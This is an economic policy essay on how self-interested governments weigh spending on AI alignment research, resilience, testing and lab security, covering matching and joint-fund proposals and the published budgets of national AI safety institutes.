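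**Country size.** A state with no developers and 1 percent of global benefits gets back only 20 cents from a dollar spent on alignment research. It also has no leading laboratory to guard or regulate, so it funds only resilience among the four programmes. It would fund alignment research on its own only if the next dollar were worth more than $100 to the world.

A country's population matters more to this choice than whether it has AI developers. India has almost 18 percent of the world's people, so if every life counts the same, a dollar spent on alignment research would bring Indians about $3.60 in benefits. That is more than they would get from a dollar spent on resilience, whether or not India has a leading laboratory.

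**Type of disaster.** Suppose that, in the original numbers, half of the expected loss from AI comes from disasters a country would survive. If the true share is a tenth and the total loss is the same, resilience spending prevents only a fifth as much harm. The next dollar spent on resilience then gives residents 54 cents of benefit in large and small states alike, so both would cut their current resilience spending.

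Refuges would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, but Shulman and Thornley class them among goods that do little for people alive today and mainly improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should build refuges when present citizens are willing to pay for them. A self-interested state would therefore fund refuges only if its residents cared about what happens after their own deaths.

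### Paying together

A small state's dollar achieves more if other countries add to it. If partners pay *m* dollars for each dollar from the state, and the next dollar is worth *R* to the world, a state with home share *h* gets a return of

(1 + *m*)·*R*·*h*

If partners add four dollars for each dollar the small state spends on alignment research, the state's return per dollar of its own rises from $0.20 to $1.00, just enough to break even. Resilience still returns $2.70. Alignment research would match that only if partners added $12.50 per dollar, so a small state with a tight budget would buy resilience first.

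Matching works only if the partners would really withhold their money when the small state refuses to pay. A large state that gets $4 at home from each dollar it spends on alignment research has little reason to withhold that money, and the small state can guess this and pay nothing.

Small states can make the threat more convincingly, because none of them would pay alone. If five such states each pay $1, each gets $1 back. If ten pay, each gets $2 back, a net gain of $1. But a state that leaves while the other nine keep paying gets $1.80 without paying anything. The agreement therefore has to make leaving costly, for example by letting the others reduce their payments too.

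The same logic applies to Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion programme. By their figures, it would bring Americans $646 billion in benefits, so it was too expensive for the United States alone. At the same value per life, it would pay for itself if the countries sharing the bill had a combined population of about 510 million. The United States and the European Union together have far more than that.

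Shulman and Thornley also suggest that the United States could persuade other countries to share the cost of their cheaper package, which they put at less than $400 billion. If others paid half, Americans would get at least $3.20 for each dollar they spent instead of $1.60. But cost-sharing may be harder to negotiate for this package than for the $1 trillion programme, because the cheaper package is worthwhile for the United States even if it pays alone, and partners that expect it to do so have less reason to contribute.

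### Proposals for joint funding

Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, has proposed a Global Alignment Fund. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) estimated that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment research. This estimate adds $100 million for government AI safety institutes to another researcher's estimate of $176 million for companies, universities and philanthropists, and leaves a generous margin for error. Fox calculated that spending would rise almost tenfold, which implies close to $4 billion a year, if 11 countries that have or plan such institutes each put an additional 1 percent of their government research budgets into alignment research.

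A joint fund's home share is the sum of its members' shares. By Fox's figures, the 11 countries have about 60 percent of the world's income. If benefits followed income, a dollar of research worth $20 to the world would be worth about $12 to the members together. They would want to keep adding money until the next dollar brought the world about $1.67, whereas a single state with a 20 percent share would stop when the next dollar brought the world $5.

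The members might still disagree about the size of the fund, because Fox's formula bases contributions on research budgets rather than benefits. Fox puts total research spending at 4.93 percent of national income in South Korea and 0.65 percent in India. If both governments fund the same share of their country's research, South Korea would pay more than seven times as much as India per dollar of national income. A self-interested South Korea would therefore want a smaller fund than India would.

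Fox argues that even failure could be useful, since governments would want to know if a serious attempt had shown that alignment was impossible. Fox also suggests offering countries without advanced models access to them in return for joining, a benefit that members could withhold from countries that don't pay. The small state in the example would break even on its contribution if access were worth 80 cents for each dollar it put in. But a promise of access would be worth less to a state that feared another shutdown like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

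*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint laboratory, the AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers and computing power and negotiate access to companies' models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could own its commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply. That would make it a mixed good, and the licences would give countries a reason to join.

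Other proposals also reserve some benefits for members. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would pool European money in an institute with one centre for staff and up to five for computing, and would share the benefits among the participating governments and businesses. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* also looks to CERN for lessons, and concludes that an international body is better suited than a national one to research on AI risks. Chatham House recounts that CERN itself grew out of an effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War, so its founders were paying for stronger European science as well as for knowledge that everyone could use.

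The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports the idea of a CERN for AI but thinks it is far from ready. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the interests of companies and countries.

Countries without leading developers could also contribute something other than money. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, mentions their role in making chips, their skilled workers, and their ability to test models independently or check compliance with agreements as neutral parties. A neutral inspector might be worth more to a joint project than the small sum its government would otherwise pay.

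Governments already match each other's money in other fields. In 2024, Canada promised up to C$300 million to support hydrogen exports to Germany, to be allocated only after Germany made a similar commitment (Government of Canada, 2024). MLex's *Germany's €200m funding for Canadian renewable hydrogen project approved in EU* (2026) reports that the two countries are now providing €200 million each. EuroHPC, a European supercomputing partnership, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. According to *Compute for Good*, €3 billion comes from the EU budget, a similar amount from the participating countries and €900 million from private members.

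These cases are easier than alignment research, which a country can read once it is published even if it refused to pay for it. Canada gets a customer for its hydrogen and Germany gets the fuel, and the owners of a supercomputer can reserve time on it for those who paid.

### Would the money be new?

A joint fund may partly replace what its members would have spent anyway. A government that planned to spend $100 million on alignment research could pay the same amount into the fund and close its own programme. If the partners in the matching example would have spent two of their four dollars without the agreement, the small state's dollar brings in only two extra dollars, and its return falls from $1.00 to $0.60.

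Canada and Germany's joint support for alignment research also buys benefits at home, which makes it hard to tell whether the spending mainly helps them or everyone. In September 2026 they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026), a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is building an AI system to monitor and restrain AI agents. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a new office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the funding would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

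Canada and Germany had discussed working with LawZero by February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). But Canada had signalled its own support before the joint announcement, The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. Canada would probably have paid something without Germany, but how much the partnership added is unknown.

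A fund could require members to maintain their existing programmes, and could count only additional money. A government could get around this by cutting its programme before joining, or by relabelling ordinary AI research as safety work. Auditors also can't count classified research they aren't allowed to see.

Payments into a single account are easy to verify. Fox would also allow each government to fund its own projects or give companies tax credits, which would leave much more room for relabelling. Ho and colleagues call negotiations over verification "always fraught", but they are writing about inspections under agreements that restrict AI development. Such inspections are far more intrusive than an audit of research grants.

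Crowding out can affect staff as well as money. Ho and colleagues worry that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build advanced models, where their work may be most useful. They suggest that researchers could hold posts at both. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share models that visitors might copy. Some tests need only an ordinary customer's access, but studying a model's inner workings requires its weights. For that research, an older model's weights are often enough.

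A LessWrong post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, discusses the objection that the world needs enforcement more than research, so a centre with no power over developers would not change their incentives. If the objection is right, the next dollar of alignment research would be worth less to the world than the $20 used in the ranking. If only half as many developers as expected adopted the results, the value would fall to about $10, and alignment research would again come last for the large state.

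Some proposals avoid the problem by putting research and control in the same institution. Scholefield and colleagues describe two, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. Only the laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations under the first proposal, and only the consortium could develop models above 10²⁴ under the second. Both limits are well below the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, so companies would have to give up work they already do. The United States would therefore contribute much of its AI industry as well as money, and a self-interested government would weigh that loss against the benefits of joining.

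## What governments actually fund

No government yet pays for a laboratory on this scale. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the federal office that tests their models has about $15 million a year. Britain spends several times as much on its own institute, although its economy is about an eighth the size.

### Budgets of the national institutes

The American office belongs to NIST and is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it recently changed its name again. Published budget figures differ because they count different money. For the 2026 financial year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and Federal Budget IQ quotes wording that allows CAISI "up to" $10 million of this. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the centre's budget at $11 million. Transformer's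 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre received from a federal technology fund and will spend over two years.

The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than half, partly by dropping local projects that members of Congress had added. A separate bill, described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would give the centre a permanent basis in law. According to Transformer, it would authorise $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the government has already assigned to it. Congress had still not agreed on the 2027 budget in early December. The temporary funding law runs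 out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million) a year, which matches £240 million spread over four years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

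The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants, computing power and advice from its scientists. In February 2026 the fund had just over £27 million and made its first awards, to 60 projects in 8 countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Australia's AI Safety Institute, a Canadian research institute and two British public funding agencies. The announcement does not give the British taxpayer's share.

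Less information is available on other countries' spending. Australia's institute will get A$30 million over four years, according to *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations that calls this too little. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous overview, puts Canada's institute at C$50 million over five years and Singapore's at S$10 million a year. These figures may be unreliable, since the overview also gives South Korea's institute, which has more than 30 staff, a yearly budget of 10 to 20 million won, or about $15,000 at most. The best measure for the EU AI Office is its staff, including the 36 people in its evaluation unit.

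### Sorting the money

The largest new British sums are for protection at home. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the October package at about £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items and got £621 million, of which £415 million is for four security programmes and the rest is for purposes such as building the country's technology base. The £415 million matches the published amounts for biosecurity, the AI Security Institute and two cyber defence programmes.

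The table sorts these sums and the other main programmes by kind, with testing and evaluation as a separate category.

| Programme | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Domestic resilience |
| UK: countermeasures against pathogens | £65 million | Domestic resilience |
| UK: National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Domestic resilience |
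| UK: National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Domestic resilience |
| UK: AI Security Institute | £240 million, plus £120 million from October 2026 | Testing, with some alignment research |
| UK and partners: Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Alignment research |
| US: CAISI | About $15 million in 2026 | Testing |
| US: NIST's other AI research | About $45 million in 2026 | Unclear |
| Canada and Germany: LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Alignment research, with benefits at home |
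| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$30 million over four years | Mainly testing |

Testing needs its own category because the same result can serve several purposes. If a test shows that a model can help people break into hospital computers, hospitals can use the result to prepare, the regulator can use it to delay the model's release, and the developer can use it to repair the safeguards. The paying country gets a large share of the benefit when its hospitals prepare, but a small share when the developer repairs the safeguards, because customers everywhere then get a safer model.

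Britain's tests often benefit people in other countries. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. When an American company fixes one of these weaknesses before release, work paid for by British taxpayers protects the company's customers worldwide.

The biosecurity money is also hard to classify, because Britain could share the laboratory's warnings and any new vaccines with other countries. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that the government wants the laboratory to become a major global institution.

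LawZero could count as industrial policy as well as alignment research because of its domestic benefits. NIST's other $45 million is even harder to classify. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress describe NIST's AI work as a mix of innovation, interpretability, testing, security and evaluation. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is close to alignment research, but much of the rest may simply help American companies sell AI.

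More than half of the British money therefore doesn't fit any one of the four kinds. The institute's £360 million is 55 percent of the £655 million total, and the October resilience programmes are the other 45 percent. The total leaves out the Alignment Project to avoid counting the same money twice. None of the roughly $60 million at NIST fits neatly either.

Two of the four kinds hardly appear in the table. Most of the cost of regulation falls outside public budgets, even in a strict country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, would get $414.2 million in 2027 under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is almost 15 times what the White House wants for CAISI. But the bureau controls exports of many technologies, and the share of this money that would go to its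 AI work is unknown.

Laboratory security is missing because spy agencies and defence ministries, which do much of this work, rarely publish what they spend on it. When American agencies share intelligence with AI companies or help vet their staff, the cost may never appear as AI spending. The largest programme with a high home share could therefore be hidden from the public.

### Does protection at home get more?

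In Britain, the four resilience programmes in the October package will receive £295 million, about 11 times the Alignment Project's total budget, which includes money from companies and foreign governments. The biosecurity work may benefit many people abroad, but the two cyber programmes alone will receive £130 million, almost five times that budget.

This is roughly what the ranking for a small self-interested state predicts, since Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's people. But the gap could also exist because protecting thousands of hospitals, councils and companies costs more than paying a few hundred researchers. Even a government that cared equally about everyone might therefore spend more on protection. Budgets don't show what the next pound would achieve in each programme, so they can't settle whether Britain has the balance wrong.

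The United States also spends much more on protection than on testing, but its protection spending may fall. The White House's 2027 budget would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). The proposed cut is 47 times CAISI's current budget. A government that put domestic benefits first would not obviously make this cut while AI models are getting better at hacking.

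The agency's work is much older than today's AI models, though, and the administration had also tried to shrink it the year before, so the cut may have more to do with the size of government than with AI. One proposed budget is also weak evidence of a trend, particularly as Congress may reject it. The institutes are only a few years old, and most of the figures above cover a single decision or year.

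### Do larger countries pay more?

In the 1960s, larger NATO members generally spent a higher share of their income on defence. Funding for AI safety institutes doesn't follow this pattern. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 40 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. Canada and Germany together have promised LawZero many times CAISI's annual budget.

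The table understates American spending because it leaves out grants from US science and defence agencies for research on making AI reliable. It also has no rows for China or Japan, so it can't show whether the United States is an exception or whether large countries in general pay less.

Another possible explanation is that American companies already pay for some alignment research, so their government may see less need to fund it. The government would then be free-riding on its own companies rather than on foreign governments. Britain has less control over what these companies do, and a public institute gives it a way to examine their models.

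According to the article in Pearls and Irritations, Australia's institute, which has a sixteenth of the British institute's funding, had no chance to test Anthropic's Mythos, while the British institute did. A developer can withhold early access, and a government that gets it can warn its own banks and power companies before anyone else. If funding secures early access, it gives the country that pays a benefit of its own, in addition to whatever the institute's tests do for the rest of the world.

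But the benefit probably diminishes quickly, since a government gains much less from a second team testing the same model. In the contribution model, this kind of home-only benefit keeps a state paying when others pay too. Several countries might then each run a small institute, even though one large institute could do most of the testing for all of them.

### From "safety" to "security"

Both institutes began with "safety" in their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". But the announcement included two changes: the institute would get a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child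 sexual abuse, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Ministers had an obvious reason to play the changes down, so later spending is better evidence than their statements. A few months after the renaming, the institute announced the Alignment Project, which funds some of the work in these budgets that least favours the country paying for it. The UK government had already opened a £5 million fund in March 2025 for research on misuse and on keeping critical systems from failing, which it said would strengthen British defences. Work on crime and national security therefore grew with the renaming, while work on alignment did not shrink.

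A change in who sees the institute's results would matter more than the name. In a statement to Parliament, the government promised to share the institute's research "with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Research that only allies can read is a club good. The Alignment Project's advisers and grant holders work in several countries, and much of what they produce will probably be open to everyone.

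The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and became a centre for "standards and innovation". By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Gates and Szakal write that its larger 2027 budget would promote the worldwide adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They write that it would also fund tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and studies of Chinese models. Spending on these goals would bring Americans a larger share of the benefit than spending on safety research alone.

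The centre's daily work seems to have changed less than its goals. Two people familiar with it told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. But in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, and by November the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

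The halt in publication didn't save any money, so it wouldn't appear in a budget table. But it raised the American share of the benefits from the centre's work, because other governments and foreign customers lost access to results that American officials can still use. It may also have made Americans worse off, because independent researchers can't check unpublished tests and American companies can't read about the weaknesses of the models they buy. The halt came before the centre's latest renaming, so the renaming didn't cause it.

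### Why Britain pays for open alignment research

The Alignment Project, which Britain funds, is the clearest case against the simple model. Under that model, Britain would get back only about 20 cents from each dollar it spends, like the small state in the worked example, so a self-interested Britain should leave the research to someone else.

It might still pay if the first few million pounds do far more good than the example assumes. At Shulman and Thornley's value per life, cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $135 billion to Britain's 69 million people. The whole £27 million fund costs about $36 million, so it would pay for itself in Britain alone if it had about one chance in 4 million of preventing such a catastrophe. A minister who cared only about Britain could believe it has that chance, though nobody can measure a chance so small.

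Partners' contributions also help British taxpayers. With the numbers from the worked example, taxpayers would break even if they paid no more than a fifth of the fund and if the partners would otherwise have spent nothing on alignment. The second condition is doubtful because OpenAI and Anthropic already had alignment researchers.

There are also explanations that the simple model leaves out:

- **Prestige.** The government announced the first grants at an international AI summit in India and described them as "cementing the UK's position as a world leader" in AI research.
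- **Influence.** A government that pays researchers and runs respected tests may have more say over international rules, and companies may be readier to show it their models.
- **Domestic industry.** Ministers argued that alignment would make people trust AI, which would lead to wider use and new jobs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise combines support for British AI firms with protection against threats.
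- **Concern for others.** Narayan said the work would help AI deliver its benefits "for everyone", and he may simply have meant it.

The grants went to projects in eight countries, which is some evidence against industrial policy as the main motive, because a government that wanted only British jobs would not fund projects abroad. But the foreign partners may have paid for those projects. Prestige and concern for others are even harder to tell apart, since both would lead a government to fund visible research and invite other countries to join. A government that cared about people abroad would keep paying even if the fund stopped attracting attention, whereas one that wanted prestige would lose interest.

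### How much the world spends on alignment

Fox's estimate of less than $400 million a year is a rough upper limit for early 2025. Fox points out that nobody had studied the question rigorously and that public data were scarce. Even $400 million is only 0.3 percent of what venture capital firms invested in AI start-ups in 2024.

Fox's allowance of $100 million for government institutes looks reasonable. The British, American, Australian, Canadian and Singaporean budgets above add up to roughly $115 million a year, if the anonymous figures for Canada and Singapore are right. But the institutes spend much of their money on testing. Fox counted the whole $100 million as alignment research, and so probably overstated what governments were paying for alignment at the time.

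Fox's limit may still be too low for 2026. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, though presumably over several years. Britain has given its institute more money, and companies have grown quickly since Fox wrote. An updated total would have to separate research that makes AI safer from research that mainly makes it sell better, and companies have little reason to publish that breakdown.

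A tally of spending would also have to avoid counting the same money twice. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project could appear once as company spending and again as part of a government programme. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the contribution complements the company's internal alignment work. If so, the British fund brought in private money that might not otherwise have gone to independent researchers. If OpenAI took the money from its own alignment teams instead, the fund changed who does the research without increasing the world's total spending on it.
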